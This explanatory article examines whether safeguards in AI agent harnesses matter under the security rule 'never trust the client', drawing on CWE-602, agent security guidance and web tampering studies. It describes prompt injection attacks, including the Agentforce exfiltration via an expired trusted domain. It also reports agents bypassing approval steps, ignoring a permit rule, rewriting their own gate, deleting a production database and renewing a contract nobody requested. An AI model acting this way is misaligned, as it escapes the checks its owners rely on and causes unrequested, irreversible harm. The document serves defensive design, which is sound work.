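# "Never trust the client" and safeguards inside AI agent harnesses

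## The rule and the parties it concerns

"Never trust the client" is a computer security rule for programs that communicate over a network. The client is the program that sends requests, such as a web browser, a game on a player's computer or a banking app. The server, or service, receives the requests, holds the data and carries out the requested actions. Under the rule, the people who build a service should make it check every request, even if the client has already done so, because whoever controls the client can remove the client's checks. The slogan is most common in online games, but security engineers apply the same rule to web shops and industrial control systems.

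AI agents introduce a new kind of client. An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model reads text and proposes actions. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the context, carries out the actions, and can refuse them or ask a person first. Many safeguards against an agent deleting the wrong database or sending the wrong email are in the harness. But the harness is still a client of the database or mail service, like any other. This raises the question of what a safeguard in the harness is worth if a service must never trust its client.

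The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. How to adapt "never trust the client" depends on what exactly the rule forbids, and on what happens between a person's request to an agent and the effect in the service.

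### The rule as a catalogued flaw

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of recurring flaws in software and hardware. The catalogue lists breaking the rule as a flaw in MITRE's *CWE-602*, titled "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", which members of the CWE community submitted in 2007. CIRCL's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a copy of the record at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the current definition. A product has the flaw if its server "relies on the client to implement a protection mechanism" meant to protect that server. This wording dates from the catalogue's latest edition, which MITRE released in October 2026 and announced in *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), but the meaning has not changed.

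MITRE illustrates the flaw with a small program for changing the address in a user's account. The client prompts the user for a username, a password and a new address. It sends the server an AUTH command with the username and password, then reads the reply. If the reply is "success", it sends a CHANGE-ADDRESS command with the username and the new address. Otherwise it prints an error message and stops.

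The server handles the two commands in separate branches of its code. The AUTH branch checks the password and returns the result. After a failed login, it leaves the connection open so that the user can try again. The CHANGE-ADDRESS branch checks that the address is well formed and writes it into the database without checking whether a login ever succeeded.

This works as intended with the original client. But an attacker deletes the lines that send AUTH, connects, and sends CHANGE-ADDRESS with somebody else's username. The server stores the address because it is well formed. Only the client's code required a login before an address change, and the attacker has deleted that code.

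CIRCL's copy of the code labels the client program "Good" and the server program "Bad". The client's login check is not a mistake and can stay, but the server needs to keep its own record of who has logged in on this connection and compare that name with the name in the command. MITRE generally advises duplicating on the server every security check that the client performs, since attackers can change values after the client has checked them or remove the check.

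The same pattern appears in real products. One online shop limited coupon use only in the pages customers see, so its server accepted any number of requests for the same coupon. An industrial control system left authentication to the client, so an attacker could pose as another user. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, the page for this flaw (CWE-602) in a public vulnerability database, lists 285 vulnerabilities. That figure counts only reports filed under CWE-602, so it doesn't measure how common the flaw is.

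In CWE-602, MITRE rates the benefit of client checks for the server's security as minimal but still finds three uses for them. Input that an unmodified client would have rejected may be a sign of an attack. A user who mistypes a value gets helpful feedback about what the program expects. The server may also spend less time on accidental errors, though MITRE expects that saving to be small. The list does not include stopping harmful actions, which is what people want from the safeguards in a harness, so under a literal reading of CWE-602 those safeguards have very little use.

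### One tool call from task to effect

Suppose a person asks an agent to delete a test database, and the model picks the production database by mistake. Most agents get from the request to the deletion in much the same way. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) give closely matching descriptions of this process. The second is a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies. It is work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under another name.

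Each step offers a possible enforcement point, a place where a check can stop the action:

1. The person gives the harness a task. The harness adds its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps, and sends everything to the model. A safeguard can already sit here, as a written instruction to ask before deleting or as a decision to leave the delete tool off the list.
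2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case a delete operation and the name of the production database. Nothing has happened to the database yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it. Training may lead the model to decline or to ask first, with no guarantee that it will do so every time.
3. The harness reads the request. It can compare the operation with a list of forbidden ones, pass it to a second model for review, show it to the person and wait for approval, or refuse it.
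4. The harness runs the tool, which sends a request to the database service together with a token, a secret that proves the caller's rights. The machine on which this happens can impose limits of its own. A sandbox restricts the files and programs within reach, and a network filter restricts the destinations.
5. The service authenticates the caller, which means that it establishes who is calling. It then authorizes the request, which means that it decides whether this caller may perform this operation on this object. If both checks succeed, it deletes the database. The service can also refuse, demand a further approval or put the deletion off.
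6. The service returns a result, the harness hands it to the model, and the loop starts again until the model has finished. A check at this stage comes too late to prevent anything, but a log or an alarm can help people notice the damage and repair it.

CWE-602 concerns the difference between step 5 and everything before it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, refers in passing to "a client such as the agent's harness", so the label "client" does not come only from critics. OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which favours putting them in the service. It also warns that no single layer of control can establish that an action is safe, and gives each layer a role: instructions guide the model's planning, a check at the tool boundary compares the proposed action with the task, and the service enforces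 limits on its own data.

Two things complicate step 3. First, the harness may not be able to see everything a general-purpose tool does. If the model proposes a command for the operating system's shell, the harness receives a line of text, but the program that line starts may send its own requests to any service it can reach. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. Here and below, a bypass is an action that reaches the service without passing the check meant to stop it. Second, the harness may be spread over several machines. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's program is usually notified of a call only after it has run. A check in the customer's code cannot stop such a call, although the customer can leave the tool switched off.

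### What a token does and does not settle

Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a good deal for agents. In a vulnerability that GCVE lists for October 2026, a user with minimal privileges could log in properly to RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, a product for industrial networks, and then schedule device operations they had no right to schedule. The server had authenticated the user but had failed to check properly what that user was authorized to do.

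A token's scope is the set of operations and objects it covers. A token might allow its holder to read every database in a project but delete none, or to delete one named test database for the next ten minutes. If the token is missing or its scope is too small, the service rejects the request with a standard error code. The agent is then expected to obtain a new token, which requires the user to log in and consent. *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), an individual proposal filed with the IETF, describes this exchange and notes that a workflow involving many services makes the user repeat the procedure many times, which becomes tiresome.

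OpenAI recommends short-lived tokens that fit one task and one service. Kasselman and colleagues call the common alternative, a fixed key that a programmer pastes into a configuration file, an "antipattern". Such a key works for anyone who holds it, does not identify the holder, and typically stays valid for a long time. Their draft also requires that the model have no access to credentials at all, so that nobody can trick it into using or revealing them. The token then belongs to the harness and its surroundings, so the service authenticates the harness.

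A broad token makes step 5 a formality. An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that used Railway as its hosting provider. Roadie's *The Agent Stack's Missing Layer* quotes what the head of Railway said afterward about an authenticated delete call: "we will honor that request".

Even a narrow token can allow an action outside the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can go on. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the permitted range, every component lets the payment through. But a renewal is a new contract, and nobody had asked the agent to make one. The payment service can check the caller, the vendor and the sum, but it can use the token to check whether the payment belongs to the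 task only if somebody has written the task into the token's scope.

### How a wrong action starts, and when it is destructive

In the CWE-602 example, the attacker modifies the client, but an agent can go wrong even when its harness is unaltered. One cause is prompt injection, in which text that the model reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In direct injection, a user types the malicious text; in indirect injection, the harness passes it to the model in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The brief's example is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to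 the attacker. Such an email changes what the model proposes in step 2, but not the code that handles the proposal in step 3.

No attacker is necessary, however. The Frontier Model Forum also points to agents that try to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. The mistaken choice of database above is an example.

Most wrong actions do little harm, because someone can reverse them. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or sends something, and is very difficult or impossible to undo. Sending a confidential file counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipient forget it. OpenAI proposes judging how much harm an agent could do by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can bring about before someone or something independent of it has to make another decision. For the agent with the broad token and no approval step, that is the loss of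 the production database. A narrower token reduces the effect, as does an approval step that the agent cannot bypass.

### Who controls which check

The six steps run through programs that belong to different parties, and a party can install checks only in what it controls. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among five roles. Applied to the database example, they look like this:

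| Party | What it controls | What the brief expects of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model that proposes the deletion | Anticipate likely uses, assess risks, work on defences against prompt injection |
| Deployer, who offers the agent to users | The environment in which the agent runs | Sandboxing, minimal access rights, monitoring, validation of inputs and outputs, audit logs where appropriate |
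| Tool or harness provider | The code that handles the model's request | No specific duties; the brief only defines the role |
| Third party, such as a merchant or host site | The service that holds the database | Possibly detect how far an agent's authority extends |
| User | The task and the permissions | Choose suitable uses, grant and revoke permissions with the risks in mind |

The brief's entry for harness providers says oddly little, given that the brief later describes the harness as a "natural control point" for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. Its entry for third parties says less than CWE-602 would require. MITRE makes whoever builds the service responsible for the decisive check, whereas the brief mentions only that such parties "may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority". The two probably differ because MITRE advises people who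 design products with a server in them, while the Forum advises those who develop, deploy and use agents. The Forum's silence on the services' duties is therefore only weak evidence that it considers them unimportant.

One organisation can also hold several of these roles. A company that runs its own harness against its own database is deployer, user and operator of the service at once, and it can put a check against deletion on either side. A company that rents its database from a hosting provider cannot change the provider's deletion procedure, but it can choose the token with the narrowest permissions, turn on any protections the provider has built, and restrict the agent through its own sandbox and harness.

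## What the rule proves and what it assumes

"Never trust the client" is a command, but it rests on a short argument:

1. The server holds something worth protecting.
2. Whoever controls the client may want to harm it or to profit at its expense.
3. That party can alter the client, or write another program that sends the same requests.
4. Therefore, a check in the client gives the server no assurance.

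The last line follows because the server receives the same request whether the client ran its check or somebody deleted the check. Where a server needs to trust a client to some degree, MITRE advises integrity checking and strong authentication, so that the server has evidence of where its input comes from.

The conclusion is only that the server's operator cannot rely on a client-side check against someone who has both a motive and the means to remove it, which is narrower than the slogan. An unmodified client still runs its checks, and they still block actions. How useful those checks are depends on who would suffer the loss if they failed and who might tamper with the client.

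### The premises applied to a harness

Suppose a company runs an agent on its own machines and rents a database from a hosting provider. The company configured the checks in the agent's harness, wants them to work, and loses its data if they fail.

The rule applies in full to the provider's own systems and its other customers' data, which no harness should be able to reach, whatever its checks do. The company's own database is different, because the party that controls the client is also the one that would be harmed. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post by the software developer Ayende, argues that an agent should have exactly the rights of the user it acts for, so that it can do no damage the user could not do alone. In the comments, he distinguishes risk to the user from risk to the system. For example, a swindler who talks a grandmother into buying gift cards creates a problem for her but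 not for her bank, while one who can trick the bank's teller creates a problem for the bank too.

A reader replied that an agent can still do damage that the user *would* not do, such as raising an automatic monthly contribution tenfold. The reader also noted that the damage is no longer contained when the user is an insider, such as a developer who has just received access to the production system. Many agents that could delete a company's database have an insider's rights, so limiting them to the user's rights leaves most of the danger in place.

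The company knows it doesn't want to destroy its own data, but the provider cannot know that a particular request came from the company, since a thief who stole the company's token could send the same one. The provider therefore has to assume a hostile motive.

That leaves the ability to alter the client. A game's player owns the machine the game runs on and can change anything on it. A model owns no machine, so it can alter the harness only if its tools can reach the harness's files or settings, which they sometimes can. The reader also gave the example of an exploit, since patched, that let the coding agent GitHub Copilot get around its own human approval step. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), the developer Christopher Meiklejohn describes letting agents repair the gate that was supposed to restrain them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the ten fixes, and he approved them. A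 company can avoid this by denying the agent write access to the harness's code and settings.

So the provider cannot rely on the company's harness, but the company can, to the extent that the checks work. The company can measure a check's value by counting how many unwanted actions reach it and how many of those it stops.

### The model as a client of the harness

The rule's premises also fit a second boundary, inside the agent, where the model is to the harness roughly what a browser is to a web shop. The harness guards tokens and data. Anyone who can put text in front of the model has some influence over what it proposes, and that person may be hostile. Training and written instructions restrain the model, but the right text can override both. The rule therefore requires the harness to check the model's calls in ordinary code, because the model may not have refused the bad ones.

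*Rogue Agents*, an article from the text-messaging company Twilio, recommends treating language models as "untrusted clients", even when the code that calls the model runs on the programmer's own server. It compares this to an online shop that takes only the item number from the browser and looks up the price itself, because otherwise someone will eventually submit a false price. In Twilio's own assistant product, the program around the model attaches the user's identity to each outgoing request. The model has no access to that field, so injected text cannot change it. The program that receives the request can then look up the user's phone number instead of accepting one from the model. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, similarly advises programmers to treat arguments supplied by the model like user input in a web application.

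Researchers build defences on the same division. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats the user and the program around the model as trusted, but allows for an attacker compromising the model while it works. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker may fully control the output of any model, but that the enforcement points work correctly. Both designs need these assumptions, and neither paper presents them as findings about harnesses in use. If a harness has a security flaw, the guarantees no longer hold.

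The harness is thus a client to the service and a server to the model. People who cite the rule to dismiss harness checks are thinking only of the service, but the same rule requires those checks when the model is the client.

### What makes a check hard to bypass

In the early 1970s, security engineers worked out what a check needs to withstand a hostile program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing computers among people with different security clearances. Commercial systems of the time had controls only "to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had not expected deliberate attacks. The panel worried about a user with legitimate access who writes hostile programs, and a hijacked model is in much the same position as that user.

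The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with it, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. The second condition is closely related to complete mediation, a principle from the same decade that requires a system to check every access to every object. Designers who follow this principle are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed.

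Anderson's example of a failure is the HIS 635, a mainframe with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory. To read or write files, however, the program called GCOS III, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Counting GCOS III as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into GCOS III in several exercises.

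An agent's safeguards vary widely by this standard. A standing instruction to ask before deleting anything fails all of Anderson's conditions. The model itself applies the instruction, and it reads it alongside every incoming email and web page, so other text can outweigh it. Nothing forces the model to check each call against the instruction, and nobody can test a large neural network completely. The instruction may still prevent many mistakes, but it is not a barrier, and experiments have measured how often models break such instructions. Meiklejohn's project required a permit file with every proposed code change, and one agent read the rule, acknowledged it and submitted a change without a permit. He compares such rules to a height-limit sign at a parking garage rather than a steel bar across the entrance.

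A check on one tool does better. Suppose a dozen lines of code in the harness require a person's approval before the database-deletion tool runs. People can read and test a dozen lines, and the agent cannot change them if it has no write access to the harness. But the check runs only when the model calls that tool. If the agent also has a shell, it can delete the same database with a command. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises against open-ended tools for this reason. An agent that needs to write a file should get a tool that writes files, since a shell would allow any other command as well. One of Meiklejohn's checks had a different gap. A script blocked submissions without a permit, but only on copies of the code where somebody had run an installer.

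Such gaps are easy to overlook in more elaborate designs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that never relies on the harness to identify the active user. By default, the gateway returns a verdict and the harness executes the call, so a harness that holds its own tokens could still execute a call the gateway refused. An optional mode prevents this by having the gateway forward permitted calls itself and obtain the credentials only after authorization. A delay between the check and the action can also create a gap. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that an early check at the gateway cannot guarantee the safety of an action that runs later.

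A sandbox that keeps tokens from the model comes closest to a reference monitor. The agent's programs run inside it, while a small relay outside holds the token and attaches it to the requests it approves. If a shell command contacts the database directly, the request arrives without a token and the service rejects it. This makes the relay's check hard to bypass, but it depends on the service as well as the relay. The agent could still bypass the check if it can read a file containing another usable token. And although the relay's code may be short, the operating system code that isolates the sandbox is not, which brings back Anderson's problem with GCOS III.

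Even a perfect monitor can enforce only the requirements in its policy. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own monitor, which has a mathematically verified core. If an attacker has tampered with a company's address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still let a message go to the wrong address.

### When the wanted and the unwanted request are identical

Under the rule, the decisive check should be in the service, but the service can't detect some mistakes. For example, an owner might ask the agent to delete an old customer database. If the owner had instead asked it to delete a different database and the model had confused the names, the agent would have sent the same bytes with the same token to a service in the same state.

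Whatever rule the service uses, it is a function *f* of the information available to it:

decision = *f*(request, token, system state)

The system state here includes the history of earlier requests. Given the same three inputs, *f* returns the same decision, so the service either allows both deletions or refuses both. Randomizing the decision does not help, because both deletions then succeed with the same probability. A second model that reviews requests inside the service does not help either if it works from the same inputs.

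*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives an example from shared supercomputers. A user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in A. A manipulated log file leads the agent to read B's data. The operating system may record only permitted activity by that user. The agent has gone beyond the debugging task, but the controls on such machines do not usually contain a description of that task.

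A similar thing happened with network traffic. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the researchers hid instructions in a web form, and an agent that later processed the form sent customer data to an outside domain. The domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A filter that compares domain names with the list would allow this traffic.

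The argument holds only while the inputs stay the same, so a service can escape it by obtaining more information. The token can name the one database that the task concerns. The service can ask the person to approve the action over a channel that the agent does not control. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes that services sign their results, so that the next service can verify that an amount or an account number comes from the user's task. A service can also treat both deletions alike and limit the harm from the mistaken one. If every deletion takes effect after a week, the owner has time to cancel the one they did not want.

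The harness has information that the service lacks, and the reverse is also true:

| Information | Available to the harness? | Available to the service? |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for | Yes | Only if someone passes it on |
| Which email or web page preceded the proposal | Yes, if the harness records it | No |
| The agent's steps in other services | Those that pass through the harness | Usually not |
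| The exact operation and object | Clear for a specific tool, often unclear for a shell command | Yes |
| Requests that bypass the harness | No | Yes |
| Other clients' use of the same data | No | Yes |
| Whether a deletion is reversible | Only if the service provides this information | Yes |

*AIRGuard* (2026) describes a check that runs between the agent and its tools and uses much of the information in the harness column. The check compares each proposed action with the user's task, the policy, the steps so far and the trustworthiness of the material that influenced the action. Ordinary token scopes carry much less information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that a scope such as "email.send" contains neither the task nor the permitted recipient.

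More information reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the owner types the wrong database name, the harness receives the same inputs as it would for a deletion the owner wanted. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows this limit in an experiment with an agent that manages files. A monitor outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 sandbox trials no file outside the token's scope was removed. But in 31 of 42 "deputy" trials, files *within* the scope were lost. The name refers to the confused deputy, a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The paper notes that the perfect scores follow from how the monitor works and do not measure its general robustness.

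### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two sides combine. Suppose agents attempt 100 unwanted deletions. Of these, 90 reach the harness's check and 10 bypass it. The check stops 80% of those that reach it, and the service can undo 95% of the deletions it carries out.

With the harness alone, 90 of the 100 deletions reach the check, which stops 72. The 18 it lets through and the 10 that bypass it destroy data, for a total of 28. With the service alone, all 100 deletions happen, but the service undoes 95, so the owner loses data in 5 cases.

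With both, 28 deletions reach the service. If the two safeguards fail independently of each other, the service cannot undo 5% of those 28, which leaves a loss of 1.4. In general, if a share *c* of the deletions passes through the check, the check stops a share *s* of those, and the service can undo a share *u*, the expected loss is

100 × (1 − *c* × *s*) × (1 − *u*).

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 5 deletions that the service cannot undo are shell commands that also wipe the backups, while the harness checks only its own deletion tool. The harness then misses all 5, and the owner loses as much as with no harness check. But if the owner wrote the check to catch permanent deletions, it might stop all 5, and the owner would lose nothing. The figures above are compatible with any loss between 0 and 5.

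Meiklejohn's gate shows how failures can overlap. When he reviewed the agents' repairs, he made the same mistake they had made in writing them, treating a sentence in a file as if it constrained the system. His review therefore added little.

For an email to an outside recipient, the service has no undo, so *u* is zero. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor on the machine where the agent runs, puts it simply: an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible once sent. The same harness figures then give a very different result:

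| Safeguard | Data lost in 100 unwanted deletions | Messages sent in 100 unwanted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Harness check alone | 28 | 28 |
| Service's undo alone | 5 | 100 |
| Both, with independent failures | 1.4 | 28 |
| Both, with any overlap of failures | 0 to 5 | 28 |

For deletions, the undo function recovers most of the databases, so the harness reduces the loss by at most 5. If failures are independent, the harness also reduces the number of databases the service has to restore from 95 to about 27. Unwanted emails have to be stopped before they leave. Raising the check's success rate from 80% to 95% would reduce the number of unwanted messages from 28 to 14.5. Even a flawless check would leave the 10 that bypass it, so the owner also has to close the routes around it.

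Safeguards can also block wanted actions, an important drawback that the example leaves out. A mail service could prevent every unwanted message by refusing to send any. *Kairos* describes the same dilemma for any monitor that can only allow or refuse actions. Such a monitor has incomplete information about the user's intent, so it must err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

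### The strict position and the case for layers

Under the strict position, the system that carries out an action must also authorize it. OWASP tells programmers to do this instead of letting a language model decide what is allowed, and to validate every request against the security policy. An agent that recommends products should connect to the database with an account that can only read the product table. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a page in Google's Android developer documentation, likewise requires services behind a model to authenticate, authorize and validate each request themselves. In Ayende's example, a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol through an agent, and the code that adds items to the cart has to stop the sale regardless of the model's output.

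There is a good case for putting the check in the service. It then applies to every client, including harnesses written after the service was built. It also keeps working when the model changes, and it does not depend on each customer's diligence. Human approval in Microsoft's Agent Framework does depend on that diligence, because tools run without approval by default. Microsoft advises programmers to require approval for irreversible operations such as deleting data or sending email, but the programmer has to turn it on.

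However, these sources are less strict about the harness than they first appear. OWASP contrasts the downstream system with the *model*. It also wants a person to approve high-impact actions, and allows that step to happen in either the downstream system or the tool the agent calls. All of Microsoft's advice concerns checks on the agent's side. Twilio recommends a gatekeeper program that checks the model's requests before it contacts the text-messaging service, and this gatekeeper is itself a client of that service. All of these sources reject reliance on the model's judgement, but they give no reason to remove checks that run in code outside the model.

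The best reply to the strict position is the argument from identical requests. A service that receives no information about the task cannot enforce the task's limits, and most customers cannot redesign a service they rent. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), if a token does not express a limit, either the service must include that limit in its checks or something must enforce it before the request arrives. If the service has no such check, the harness or a gateway in front of the service has to enforce the limit.

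O'Reilly's article makes the case for such a layer with the example of an agent that approves invoices. Ordinary code compares each proposed payment with a list of approved vendors, asks a person about anything above $10,000 and rejects anything above $50,000. If injected text leads the model to propose a payment of $1.2 million, the code discards the proposal and no request leaves the company. The check only compares two numbers, so it does not need to detect the injection. However, it requires a structured call that states the amount. Judging whether an email is a phishing attempt involves no such structure, so for these cases the article recommends human review and keeping the consequences reversible instead.

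The strongest objection to layers is that they can make people overconfident. O'Reilly's article itself warns that every uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. A company that trusts its approval prompt may leave in place a token that can delete everything, and then a single bypass of the prompt is enough to lose it all. Layers can also delay repairs. Meiklejohn's gate eventually worked as designed, and every change arrived with a valid permit and passing tests, but one of those changes left every page of his app blank during a live concert. The normal repair route would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the gate, so he bypassed it and restored the old version directly at his hosting provider.

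This objection counts against replacing a narrow token or an undo function with a harness check, but not against using the check alongside them, provided that the owner finds out what the check actually stops and keeps an emergency override that the agent cannot use.

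## Studies of web and mobile applications that relied on client checks

Web developers had to choose between client and server checks long before AI agents existed, and security researchers have measured what happens when a service relies on the client for protection. Their results strongly support the rule "never trust the client" for checks that protect a server from its users. But web servers also rely on browsers for a different kind of check, and many of a harness's safeguards are more like that kind.

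### What a form checks and what the server receives

Many web forms check their contents before the browser sends them. *Automated detection of parameter tampering opportunities and vulnerabilities in web applications* (Bisht, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a checkout form with JavaScript code, which runs in the browser and rejects negative quantities, long names and special characters in the delivery instructions. Checking in the browser saves the customer from waiting for the server's reply and reduces the server's work.

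The customer can switch JavaScript off, edit the program or write the request by hand. If the server repeats none of the checks, it will accept any value in any field, including choices that were never in a menu, and it may act on fields that the form does not contain.

Some early online shops even left the price to the browser. They put it in a hidden field, a part of the form that the browser sends back but does not display:

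```
<input type="hidden" name="item" value="4711">
<input type="hidden" name="price" value="400.00">
<input type="text" name="quantity" value="1">
```

A customer who saves the page, changes 400.00 to 4.00 and submits it sends this request:

```
item=4711&price=4.00&quantity=1
```

The server should refuse this order, or ignore the submitted price and look up item 4711 in its own price list. The customer can choose the item and quantity, but the server still has to check that the item exists and the quantity is positive. OWASP's *Web Parameter Tampering* describes the same attack on values in cookies and web addresses.

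### Eleven shopping carts

*Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications*, published by the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS) in February 2000, lists eleven shopping-cart programs that let customers change prices. Customers could alter hidden price fields, hidden discount fields or prices in the web address that adds an item to the cart. The programs stored the false price in the order database or emailed it to the shop in an invoice. As a stopgap, ISS advised shop owners to verify the price of every item in every order, but this check could come too late if the site charged credit cards immediately.

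Several of the programs also checked that the order came from an appropriate site. They used the referrer, a header in which browsers usually report which page a request came from. However, they accepted requests without the header, and Internet Explorer 5.0 omitted it when a user submitted a page saved on their own disk. An attacker could also forge the header.

By the end of a 45-day notice period, one vendor had finished securing its program, seven had made improvements and three had given no information about a fix. Cart32 was among the seven. In May, Levy (2000) pointed out on the Bugtraq security mailing list that someone had again reported the same or a similar hole in Cart32.

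ISS also recommended a fix that leaves the price in the form. The server computes a checksum from the form's data and a secret key, then recomputes it when the form comes back. The customer can still change the price, but cannot produce the matching checksum without the key.

The alert gives no number of programs tested, so the eleven cannot be turned into a rate. Nor does it report any actual thefts.

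### Comparing the form with the server

To search for such flaws automatically, a tool needs some standard for which requests a server ought to refuse. Bisht, Hinrichs and colleagues (2010), in *NoTamper*, took that standard from the client. Their tool, also called NoTamper, reads a form and its JavaScript and works out which inputs the form would reject. For an input *I*, let *p*client(*I*) and *p*server(*I*) be true if the client and the server respectively accept it. The tool looks for inputs where

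*p*server(*I*) = true and *p*client(*I*) = false.

NoTamper has no access to the server's code, so it sends the server some inputs that the form would accept and some that the form would reject, then compares the resulting pages. If an input that the form would reject produces nearly the same page as a valid one, the server has probably accepted it. A person then has to check whether the input does harm.

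In the 2014 paper, the team added a second tool, WAPTEC, which also analyses the server's code and the database's rules. They examined one form in each of six open-source programs and three live websites, and confirmed 47 exploits across eight of the nine applications.

The total overstates the number of separate mistakes. One content management program, DcpPortal, accounts for 32 of the 47 because the team found 16 inputs in it that each caused trouble in two database operations. Counting each such input once across all nine applications leaves 30. The researchers also picked forms with interesting client checks, in programs that earlier papers had used as test cases, so eight out of nine is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

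In the six open-source programs, NoTamper found 21 of the 45 exploits that WAPTEC found, and raised 23 false alarms. In one false alarm, the server had silently replaced an out-of-range birth date with zeros, which shows that a server can be safe against an input without rejecting it.

Some of the confirmed flaws were serious. At selfreliance.com, an online bank with over 30,000 customers, the transfer form let customers choose both accounts from menus that listed only their own. The server did not check that the submitted accounts belonged to the customer, and the researchers moved one dollar between the accounts of two unrelated people. On codemicro.com, a computer shop, entering a negative quantity of one product reduced the price of the whole order. Both sites fixed the problem within about a day. In Landshop, a program for property listings, a user could delete someone else's listing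 by entering its number in a hidden field. Checks in the owner's browser could not have prevented this, because the request came from another person's browser.

Bisht and colleagues give two reasons why servers lack these checks. Some developers do not realise that the server needs them, while others write the checks twice, usually in two programming languages, and later update only one copy. A related patent application by Bisht, Hinrichs and Venkatakrishnan (2013), *System and a Method for Automatically Detecting Security Vulnerabilities in Client-Server Applications*, proposes protecting existing sites with a program that runs between the browser and the server, on a machine the user does not control. The program extracts the checks from each form sent to the browser and applies them to whatever the browser sends back.

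### Payment services and mobile apps

Deciding where to put checks is harder when two services share a transaction. In *How to Shop for Free Online*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2011) studied shops that leave payment to an outside company such as PayPal or Amazon Payments. They found serious flaws in the shop software NopCommerce and Interspire, the online shops Buy.com and JR.com, and Amazon Payments. Depending on the flaw, a shopper could set an arbitrarily low price, reuse one payment for further orders or avoid paying.

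The shopper's browser carries messages between the shop and the payment company. If the shopper lowers the amount in one of these messages, the payment company correctly reports that it has received a payment for the order, so the shop has to compare the sum with its own price before it ships anything. Bisht and colleagues treat such a pair of companies as one server whose checks are split between them. Wang and colleagues chose a few prominent products, so their paper shows that experienced companies make this mistake but not how often.

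Mendoza and Gu (2018), in *Mobile Application Web API Reconnaissance*, extended the comparison to mobile apps. Their tool, WARDroid, analyses an Android app to find the checks it makes before sending a request, then tests whether the server makes them too. Among 10,000 popular free apps from Google's app store, they detected problems in the services behind more than 4,000. That figure includes 1,743 apps that communicated without encryption, which is a separate weakness. It also comes mainly from automated detection, although the researchers tested 1,000 apps further. The sample is far larger than NoTamper's, but the individual findings are less certain.

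The flaw persists. CIRCL's database listed 285 vulnerabilities under CWE-602 in mid-October 2026. In one, the staff-monitoring product WorkExaminer checked the result of a login only in its administration program, so an attacker who could reach the server could gain administrator access without a password. In another, students could insert invented quiz results into the records of the learning platform InQuizitive. MITRE also cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that found 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten vendors. Several of these vendors had left authentication to the client, but the 56 include other kinds of flaw.

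### What the studies leave unmeasured

These researchers all looked for checks missing from the server. None of them counted the honest mistakes that checks in the client prevent, but an agent's owner needs to know how many such mistakes a harness prevents.

The bank's menus did not stop the researchers, who wrote their own requests, but the menus did keep customers with ordinary browsers from mistyping account numbers. Among 30,000 customers, that may have prevented quite a few misdirected transfers. Measuring the benefit would require recording how often the client rejects an input, what the user meant to enter, and what the server would have done with the mistake.

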